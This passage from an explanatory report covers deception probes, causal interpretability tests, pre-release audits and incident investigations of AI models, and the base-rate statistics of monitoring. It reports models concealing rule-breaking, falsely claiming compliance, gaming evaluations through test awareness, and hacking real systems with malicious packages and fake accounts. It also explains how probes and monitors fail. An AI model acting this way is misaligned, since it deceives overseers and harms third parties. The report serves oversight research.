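The correction does not affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold but do vary with the model and the kind of lie. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same training instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, the AUROC for sandbagging was 0.518, barely better than guessing. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, rather than instructed to lie, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, with lies and honest answers weighted equally.

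### Which instructions to train on

Natarajan and colleagues, in work first released in February 2026, examined which choices in building such a probe matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens included. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B and found the instructions just as dominant.

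They then wrote pairs aimed at 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The original honest-or-deceptive pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets, and matching the pair to each set raised the average to 0.797. On one set of lies told under pressure, the original pair scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best targeted pair scored 0.697.

In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. The researchers asked it whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe trained on the original pair flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the original probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

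The average of 0.797 relies on hindsight, so the researchers also ran a fairer test. They generated new examples of each kind of deception and used the probe meant for that kind. This probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but less reliably than the average suggests.

Probes trained on examples from the test sets did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the honest answers from the deceptive ones, but the probes trained on the generic pairs missed much of it.

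The work shifted attention from the choice of layer or facts to how the training instructions defined deception, but it did not settle how to train a broader probe. Cooney and colleagues tried its more varied training sets and found no improvement; median accuracy went from 0.84 to 0.81. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with a single large, varied collection of falsehoods. They tested their probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their real one. After each step, they appended a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's score for the answer "no" with its score for "yes". Their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. Accuracy was still improving as they added training data.

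### What a score establishes

A high score means the activations resemble those of the training examples labelled as having the condition. In the strategic deception probe, that label recorded which instruction came before the statement. The score might therefore reflect an intention to deceive or the persona the instruction set up.

Von Klinski and colleagues separated these possibilities using personas that give false answers. The probe scored 0.862, where 1 is perfect, when only the false answers came from a model playing such a persona. The score fell to 0.438 when the same persona gave both the true and false answers. Much of the first result apparently came from detecting the persona.

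A probe can even do well on activations from a model that didn't produce the deception. *AgentDecept* took its deceptive runs from Gemini, replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that second model. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, although GLM-4.7-Flash was only processing a record of the deception. Such a probe may be useful for auditing, but its success is not evidence about what happened inside Gemini.

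A probe's output of 0.88 does not mean that a flagged case has an 88% chance of having the condition. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of cases with and without the condition, and that mix would be very unusual in deployment.

Even if a probe detects exactly the right property, the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed that models use the properties probes detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use the information a probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, which researchers must then test by intervening on the model.

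Bajwa and Poesio ran such an intervention with their own probes. They measured how well each probe detected a behaviour, then added its weights to the model's activations to see whether the behaviour changed. For deception, the logistic regression probe was better at detecting the behaviour, but the difference-of-averages probe was better at changing it. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, the reverse was true.

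## The expensive test: causal analysis of flagged cases

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so a flag doesn't show whether the detected state had any effect. More probing can't show this either, which is why analysts use causal analysis.

In an invented example, an agent has to back up 400 files and write a short report. Its instructions include the sentence "Failed files go to the director." The log lists three files that failed to copy, but the agent writes "The backup is complete", and a deception probe flags that sentence. The analysts suspect that the model represents itself as concealing the failures and that this representation causes the false report. A possible harmless explanation is that the model took the instruction to mean that failures belong in a separate message to the director, and that the concept of concealment was active but had no effect.

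The analysts need a baseline before they intervene on the model's internals. They rerun the flagged conversation 100 times and get the false report in 80 runs. Then they change one word of the instructions, so that renamed files instead of failed files go to the director, and get the false report in 4 of 100 runs. This second conversation is the matched benign run. Ideally the two prompts have the same number of tokens, so that every token in one has a counterpart in the other.

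### Four experiments on one conversation

Patching copies activations from one run into another. The analysts record the activations at a chosen layer and token in the benign run, then write them over the activations at the same place in the flagged run. The model continues from the copied activations. Here the analysts would patch the tokens just before the false sentence, at the layer the probe reads. If the model now reports the three failures, something in the replaced activations caused the false report. If it still writes that the backup is complete, the cause lies in other activations. The analysts can also copy the other way to test whether the flagged activations are enough to produce a false report in the benign run.

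A patch replaces everything the model computed at that place, including its reading of the rule about the director, so patching alone can't show that concealment was responsible.

Ablation is narrower because it removes a single direction or component. Suppose concealment corresponds to the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a token has the activations x = (2, 1, 3). The overlap x·d is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2d from x leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has no overlap with d and is otherwise unchanged. Researchers can also ablate a whole component, such as an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens), by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts.

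Steering adds a direction instead of removing it. Adding 3d to the same activations gives (3.8, 3.4, 3). The analysts would do this in the benign run, where the model normally reports the failures, and see whether it starts to hide them. They would also try adding random vectors of the same length as 3d, since any large change to the activations might disrupt the model's work.

An attribution graph works backwards from a piece of output, such as the word "complete". Researchers first break the activations down into features, which are recurring patterns that they try to label by looking at the texts that activate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few features at a time. An algorithm then estimates how much each feature contributed to the output and to later features. These links are estimates of what would happen if a feature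 changed, so researchers still have to test the important ones by ablation or steering.

The table gives invented results that would support the suspicion or count against it. The numbers are false reports per 100 runs.

| Experiment | Concealment drives the report | Concealment has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged run, unchanged | 80 | 80 |
| Patch benign activations into the flagged run | 10 | 79 |
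| Ablate the concealment direction in the flagged run | 12 | 81 |
| Steer the benign run towards concealment | 60 (random directions: 5) | 5 (random directions: 5) |
| Attribution graph for "complete" | Strong path through a concealment feature | Main path through a feature for separate messages; the concealment feature leads nowhere |

Real results are rarely this clear. If ablation lowered the count from 80 to 50, concealment might cause some of the false reports, or the analysts might have removed only part of the representation. The right-hand column also supports a narrower conclusion than the left-hand one, because it rules out only one representation at the layers and tokens the analysts tried. The model could still be hiding the failures by some other means.

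### Translating activations into text

All four experiments start from a hypothesis. In the backup case it came from the probe, but investigators often know only that a model did something odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their translation tool, a natural language autoencoder, for such situations. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of the activations from one token. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original activations from that description alone.

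Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Always outputting the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first trained the two copies on summaries written by another model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training on reconstruction raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8. In some early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the score rose.

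This training doesn't directly reward true statements, and the descriptions contain many false ones. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular source that the text never mentioned. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify any one claim. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

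These checks covered only claims about the input text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activations don't contain. If it described the backup agent as planning to hide the failures, the analysts would have a better hypothesis, but they would still need to run the ablation to test it.

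Researchers can sometimes check an explanation without changing the model's internals. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the translations referred to Russian long before the reply began. The word "vodka" in the message was a possible cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

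In other cases the researchers did intervene. They had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the translation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Overall, the steering worked about half the time.

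For the arithmetic problem with the rigged tool, they used an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's output. This fits the explanation that the model relied on an answer it had computed earlier, which doesn't require any plan to deceive.

### Audits before release

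Evaluation awareness has received much of this attention, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. It also reports them in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although in those runs the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

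These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the translations referred to an evaluation. Checking more tokens would presumably have raised the figures. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The model's open remarks took up a small part of replies thousands of tokens long, and even the tokens next to them had translations that didn't mention a test.

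In 2025, Anthropic used steering to test whether this awareness changes behaviour. According to the system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and reran safety tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of them, which suggests that recognising the test had accounted for some of its good behaviour.

To build the steering direction for Opus 4.6, researchers took the activations for prompts stating that the model was being tested and subtracted those for matched prompts without that statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the direction to check their own measurements. Steering towards awareness raised the measured rate of awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. They also re-examined nine alignment evaluations from the original audit. The model showed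 almost no awareness on six of them even without steering, and on the other three its awareness fell steadily as they steered more strongly against it. These results support the measurement, but they don't support any particular claim about why the model behaved well.

AISI repeated this kind of experiment with more controls. According to gentic.news, its researchers tested directions similar to Anthropic's alongside many unrelated to evaluation or alignment. One came from the difference between placing a book on the bottom shelf and on the top shelf. If steering with the bookshelf direction changed a model's behavior as much as steering against evaluation awareness did, the change would provide little evidence about awareness.

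Audits have also found apparent concealment. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report translations that described the added line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, though the model's text contained no such reasoning.

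Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes another case, in which the same model gave itself permission to edit a file it should not have had access to, then removed the evidence, commenting that it was just tidying up. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active, and the verbalizer described the action as "cleanup to avoid detection". The match between the two tools' results makes it more likely that the model represented concealment, but both tools only read activations. Someone would have to suppress the representation and rerun the episode to show that it led the model to remove the evidence.

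The audit exercise with the chocolate recipes gives a rough idea of how much the translations help. The auditor was an AI agent that could question the altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and inspect its internals. According to Anthropic, when the agent had no access to the training data, it found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translation tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

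Success also depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. A version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned the model's specific odd preferences but never the motive behind them.

### Investigations after incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for more cases, the company searched the text of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search and found only the same four incidents. Anthropic then analysed three of them in depth, and examined the model's internals only at this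 stage.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said in July that its models appeared to believe this, but has since written that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

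Some of the most informative experiments changed the transcript rather than the activations. Researchers restarted the model from a chosen point, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. These causal experiments on the input suggest that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation was not the reason it continued.

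Anthropic also analysed the activations, but the results were less decisive. They weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic had reported more firmly that interpretability analyses indicated the model was generally aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. That general finding does not settle what happened in one particular run.

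In the separate UK incident, in July 2026, AISI tested several models' hacking skills with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the model sent malicious code to a software developer unconnected to the test, then used fake accounts to press for its approval, but the developer never accepted it.

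AISI investigated by recreating the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared the model's actions with its answers to their questions. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers concluded that evaluators should treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the scene as a simulation in its reasoning.

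Newer models behaved much better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test and were being cautious. Reading transcripts is unlikely to show which explanation is right, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers could try suppressing the models' representation of being tested, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and check whether the attacks return.

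### What the analysis costs

Published figures on compute are incomplete, and the most detailed are for natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Each use also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every token it explains. At two operations per parameter per token, one explanation takes roughly 27 trillion operations, tens of millions of times as many as a probe that reads every layer of the same model uses for one token.

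Translating 50 tokens of a transcript therefore means generating about 25,000 tokens, and a full 10,000-token transcript would require 5 million. The researchers consider about 10,000 tokens the practical limit for a single transcript. The runs in Anthropic's September assessment each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so investigators of such incidents would have to choose which passages to translate.

Human time may be the tighter constraint. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic wrote that people needed a few hours to understand the attribution graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Tools have improved since then, but full investigations still take weeks. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. That investigation covers all the evidence, not just the models' internals.

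### How causal analysis goes wrong

An intervention can push the model into a state it never enters on its own. After a patch, the later layers receive a mixture of two conversations, a kind of input that did not occur in training. If ablating the concealment direction made the backup agent write nonsense, the number of false reports would fall, and a careless analyst would take this as confirmation that the direction causes concealment. Some of the poetry experiments damaged the output in this way, producing, for example, a line about "a mouse in a house of a cat". In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked that the steered model still answered with a number every time.

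Even a coherent result may hold only under narrow conditions. In that experiment, small changes to the prompt affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

Backup components in a model can also hide a real cause. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2, a small early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy "Mary" into the answer. When they disabled these heads, others that had previously contributed little copied the name instead. An analyst who ran only the ablation would have concluded that the original heads didn't matter. Similarly, ablating one representation of concealment could leave the false reports unchanged because another replaced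 it.

Two methods can give different results when testing the same hypothesis. In the couplet experiment, steering towards "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time, but patching the edited activation directly into Opus 4.6 had no effect, so patching alone would have made a real plan look irrelevant. The same kind of patch worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens or be imperfectly preserved in the translation.

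Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can create the behaviour it is meant to reveal. A strong enough push towards deception might make almost any model deceive, even one that had never deceived before. The couplet experiment had a mild form of this problem. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. The number experiment is better evidence, because the researchers changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and this change did not tell the model to give odd numbers. Steering in random directions had less effect.

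The analyst's choice of hypothesis is harder to control for. In the audit exercise, the motive came from invented documents in the model's early training data. Auditing agents that could search only this early data outperformed agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access apparently assumed the problem lay in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. An analyst who suspects deception can likewise spend days testing deception features and never test for a misread instruction.

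Causal analysis therefore has its own sensitivity and specificity, but nobody can calculate them directly without a better test to supply the true answers. Backup components and badly chosen layers lower its sensitivity, and its specificity falls when steering creates behaviour or an ablation breaks the model. The audit exercise's figure of 12% to 15% resembles a sensitivity for one kind of auditor and one planted motive. The exercise gives no specificity because its only target had the motive.

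Both measures also depend on how much evidence the analysts demand. Suppose patching, ablation and steering each confirm 80% of concerning cases and wrongly confirm 10% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, analysts who required all three to confirm a case would confirm 51% of the concerning cases and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In practice the errors overlap, because ablation and steering often use the same direction, and patching and steering often use the same benign run. If the direction represents something other than concealment, ablation and steering can both wrongly confirm a harmless case.

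## Base rates and what a flag is worth

If developers use probe flags to choose cases for causal analysis and most flags are false alarms, analysts will spend most of their time on harmless conversations. How often a flag is right depends on the probe's error rates and the base rate of the target condition.

Suppose a developer screens 1,000,000 conversations, and 100 of them have the condition. The probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which gives these counts:

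| | Condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is 0.18%, or about one flag in 557.

These numbers are invented, but a false positive rate near 5% is plausible for a first test. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe in Anthropic's production system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next classifier. The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and the true rate would differ between conditions. It may be much lower for extreme conduct, since Anthropic found only four incidents of unauthorised access in its search of about 481 million transcripts.

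The probe is still useful. Flagged conversations are 18 times as likely to have the condition as conversations in general, and only about 1 in 95,000 unflagged conversations has it. But a second test would have to rule out 49,995 false alarms.

### From counts to a formula

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. Write s for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and r for the base rate. Then

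positive predictive value = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

The numerator is the share of all cases tested that the test flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not. For the mammogram described earlier, a prevalence of 0.8% gives 0.0072 / (0.0072 + 0.0694), or 9%, and a prevalence of 20% gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.056), or 76%.

Calder and colleagues also give the rule in terms of odds, which are easier to use for a single patient:

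prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is s / f. It is 12.9 for the mammogram and 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 for the probe. In the running example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9,999, so after a flag they are 18 to 9,999, which is again a probability of 0.18%.

Reducing false positives would improve the predictive value more than raising the probe's sensitivity would. Raising sensitivity to 100% would only increase the predictive value from 0.18% to 0.20%, whereas halving the false positive rate would almost double it. For half of the flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. With a sensitivity of 90%, that requires a false positive rate of 0.009%.

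Published probes are some way from that figure. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected to detect cyberattack requests had a false positive rate of 0.7% on short, ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

A higher base rate can make a probe's flags reliable when a better probe can't. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. If that was the true rate of recognition, a probe for it with the running example's error rates would be correct in 86% of its flags on that benchmark.

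### What AUROC and balanced test sets hide

Researchers often test a probe on equal numbers of cases with and without the condition. On 1,000 of each, the probe in the running example would flag 900 cases correctly and 50 wrongly, so 95% of its flags would be right. In deployment, at the same threshold, 0.18% of its flags are right.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for hijacked or anomalous agents. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers also tested their own detectors, which read records of an agent's tool calls rather than its activations. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2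 false alerts for every true one, so only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. By the formula above, about 80% would have been correct on a balanced test set.

Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes one detector applied to three pools of data. In two of them, 100% and 82% of the cases were genuine, and on average 95.5% of the detector's flags were right. That figure depended on the base rate as well as the detector. In the third pool, where 10.5% of cases were genuine, 18.3% of the flags were right, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule had predicted.

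A balanced test set can make a useless monitor look respectable. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) pairs ethical and unethical sequences of actions, and monitors must predict from the early steps which sequences will turn out to be unethical. It scores the monitors by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.774 on average. A very small language model scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, the score a monitor gets on balanced data by flagging every sequence as unethical. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, flagging every sequence would score 0.0002.

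A probe with a high AUROC can miss every case at a strict threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One had an AUROC of 0.92 across single attempts at a task. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, counting ten attempts at each, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent did something unsafe. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds a similar gap in criminal justice, where major studies of tools for assessing defendants before trial typically report the area under the curve but rarely the predictive value at the threshold in use.

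Small test sets also can't show that a probe's false positive rate is low enough. Gao shows that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, flags no more than 5% of harmless cases. One experiment had only 23, so no threshold qualified, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874. By the same formula, certifying the 0.009% false positive rate required in the running example would take about 33,000 harmless conversations without a single flag.

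### Messages and conversations

Many probes score each message separately, and developers may then quote a false positive rate per message. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the conversation. If the rate is 0.01% per message and errors are independent, the chance over 50 messages is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%. At 5% per message, it is about 40% after only ten messages.

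But errors are rarely independent. A user writing a novel about a con artist might set off a deception probe in message after message. Gao points out that the false-alarm rate per message only limits what the rate per conversation can be. The rate per conversation can be as low as the rate per message, if all the false alarms fall in the same few conversations, or as high as that rate times the number of messages per conversation.

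In the running example, it matters a great deal how the probe's false flags are spread across conversations. Suppose each of the million conversations has 50 messages and the probe wrongly flags 0.01% of all messages, or about 5,000. If it flags every message in a few conversations, about 100 harmless conversations are affected, but if the errors are scattered independently, nearly 5,000 are. Assuming the probe still catches 90 of the 100 conversations with the condition, 47% of the flagged conversations have it in the first case and 1.8% in the second. To learn which figure to expect, a developer needs to test the probe on whole conversations as long as those in actual use, because tests on single messages don't show how the errors cluster.

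Clustering also affects how much a second flag in the same conversation adds. Suppose a probe with a likelihood ratio of 18 per message flags two messages. If the results are independent given whether the condition is present, the two flags multiply the odds by 324, and the chance that the conversation has the condition rises to 3.1%. If the novel set off both flags, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.18%. Running the same probe again on the same saved activations also adds nothing, because it gives the same score.

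### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

All of these calculations need a base rate, and a developer who has only a probe might hope to work it out from the share of conversations flagged. Rogan and Gladen published a method for this in 1978. The flag rate is made up of correct and false flags, s × r + f × (1 − r). Solving for the base rate gives

r = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

In the running example this is (0.050085 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 0.0001, which is the true base rate. But the estimate depends on a difference of only 85 flags in a million conversations. The probe would flag 50,000 if no conversation had the condition, and it flags 50,085 with the 100 real cases.

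A small error in the assumed false positive rate changes the expected number of flags by much more than those 85. The table shows the effect if the developer assumes 5% but the true rate is slightly different.

| True false positive rate | Conversations flagged | Estimated cases per million (true number: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 49,085 | −1,076 |
| 5.0% | 50,085 | 100 |
| 5.1% | 51,085 | 1,276 |

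Even a developer who knew both error rates exactly would have trouble estimating the base rate from the number of flags, because chance alone makes that number vary by about 218 (one standard deviation) in a million conversations. Reducing the standard error of the estimate to a tenth of the base rate would take about 660 million conversations.

Epidemiologists have met the same problem at much higher base rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured in only 32 people without HIV.

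A better-known case is a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020. Of 3,330 people tested, 50 were positive, and the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. This implied that the virus was much less deadly than other estimates suggested. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the results in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, so its false positive rate was uncertain. It might have been close to the 1.5% of people who tested positive, in which case nearly all the positive results were false. Their estimate of the share infected was 0% to 1.8%, which allowed for this uncertainty but not for how the sample differed from the county.

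Their method also avoids impossible answers by restricting the base rate to values between 0 and 1. The simple correction gives a negative base rate whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false positive rate, and Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) say in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this happens often. But restricting the range doesn't supply the missing information, and the result in the running example would still be very uncertain.

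Researchers have begun to use the correction for language models that grade other models' answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) warns against measuring a grader's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. A grader's accuracy can be summarized as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. On a set of biology questions, this figure was 0.38 when the grader assessed one model and 0.09 when it assessed another. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

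A probe's error rates can also change when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold but barely changed AUROC. In the running example, a change of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to ruin the estimate, so the developer would have to remeasure the rate very precisely after every update.

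The flag rate is more useful for estimating the false positive rate than for estimating the base rate. In late 2020, Slovakia tested 3.6 million people for the coronavirus without systematically checking the positive results. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* (Hledík, Polechová and colleagues, 2021) examines a county where only 100 of 34,307 tests were positive. Even if all 100 were wrong, the false positive rate could hardly have been above 0.4%. The same reasoning works for a probe that does better than chance. In the running example, the flag rate of 5.01% is an upper limit on the false positive rate and almost equal to it, but it only rules out base rates above about 5.6%.

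Developers can instead take a random sample and examine everything in it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an evaluation of 8,600 real coding transcripts, in which language models judged whether the agent had oversold its success or weakened the monitoring of its work. This is a sensible way to study common faults, but for a condition with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain about one case on average, and the judges would probably produce more false positives than that.

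### When the case is a whole model

When an auditor tests a whole model for a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive its users, the base rate is what statisticians call a prior, a judgement of how likely this one model is to have the disposition. The auditor can't use a frequency from a large population, because a developer releases few models and they differ in ways that may matter. Running copies of one model don't enlarge the sample, since they share the same weights and either all have the disposition or all lack it.

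Suppose an auditor gives a 1% chance that a model has the disposition, and a test with the same error rates as before flags the model. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%. This is higher than the 0.18% for a flagged conversation only because the auditor started from 1% instead of 0.01%.

Doctors make this kind of judgement about individual patients. Calder and colleagues describe two people with chest pain who both have a positive treadmill test, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. One is a smoker in their mid-60s with high blood pressure, and a doctor might put their chance of heart disease at 75% before the test. The other is a healthy 30-year-old, whose chance is perhaps 0.1%. The positive result raises these chances to 90% and 0.3%.

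One objection is that a doctor's priors draw on records of many similar patients, while an auditor has almost nothing comparable. If none of ten earlier models had the disposition, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Even that limit assumes that the earlier audits were right and that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if its developers trained it differently.

The choice of prior also largely determines the probability after a flag. After the same flag, an auditor who started at 0.1% would end at 1.8%, and one who started at 10% would end at 67%. People could therefore choose a prior that supports the release decision they already want. Verbal ratings leave even more room for interpretation. In a risk report on one of its models, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low". That rating covers more than the chance of a single disposition, but readers could reasonably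 attach quite different numbers to it.

Some statisticians would object to any such number because the model either has the disposition or doesn't, and 15% is not the frequency of anything. Bayesians usually reply that the number describes how confident the auditor should be. Either way, the developer has to decide whether to release the model, and ignoring the flag makes sense only if the disposition was unlikely to begin with or wouldn't do much harm. Stating the prior at least lets others dispute it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the likelihood ratio and the results for several priors, so readers can see how much the results depend on the prior.

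But the likelihood ratio may be the weaker part of the calculation. The probe's 5% false positive rate applies to conversations, not models. In an audit of 10,000 conversations, the probe would flag about 500 even if the model were harmless. The auditor needs a separate rule for when to flag the model, such as more than 600 flagged conversations, and has to measure that rule's error rates on other models. Testing the rule on ten cleared models can't rule out a false positive rate of 26%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio might be only 3.5, and a flag would raise a 1% prior to 3.4%.

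### Many probes on one model

Auditors will probably run more than one probe. If they run 20, each wrongly flagging 5% of harmless models, and the probes' errors are independent, a harmless model has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. Even if every model with the disposition were flagged by at least one probe, the likelihood ratio for "at least one flag" would be about 1.6, which raises a 1% prior only to about 1.6%. An auditor who ran 20 probes and reported only the one that fired, with its likelihood ratio of 18, would greatly overstate the evidence.

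Requiring several flags reduces false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that check people against many attributes and flag those who match enough of them. As the required number of matches rises, false flags fall very quickly, but past a certain point the system also starts to miss real targets. If an auditor required at least 5 of the 20 probes to fire, they would wrongly flag 0.26% of harmless models, again assuming independent errors.

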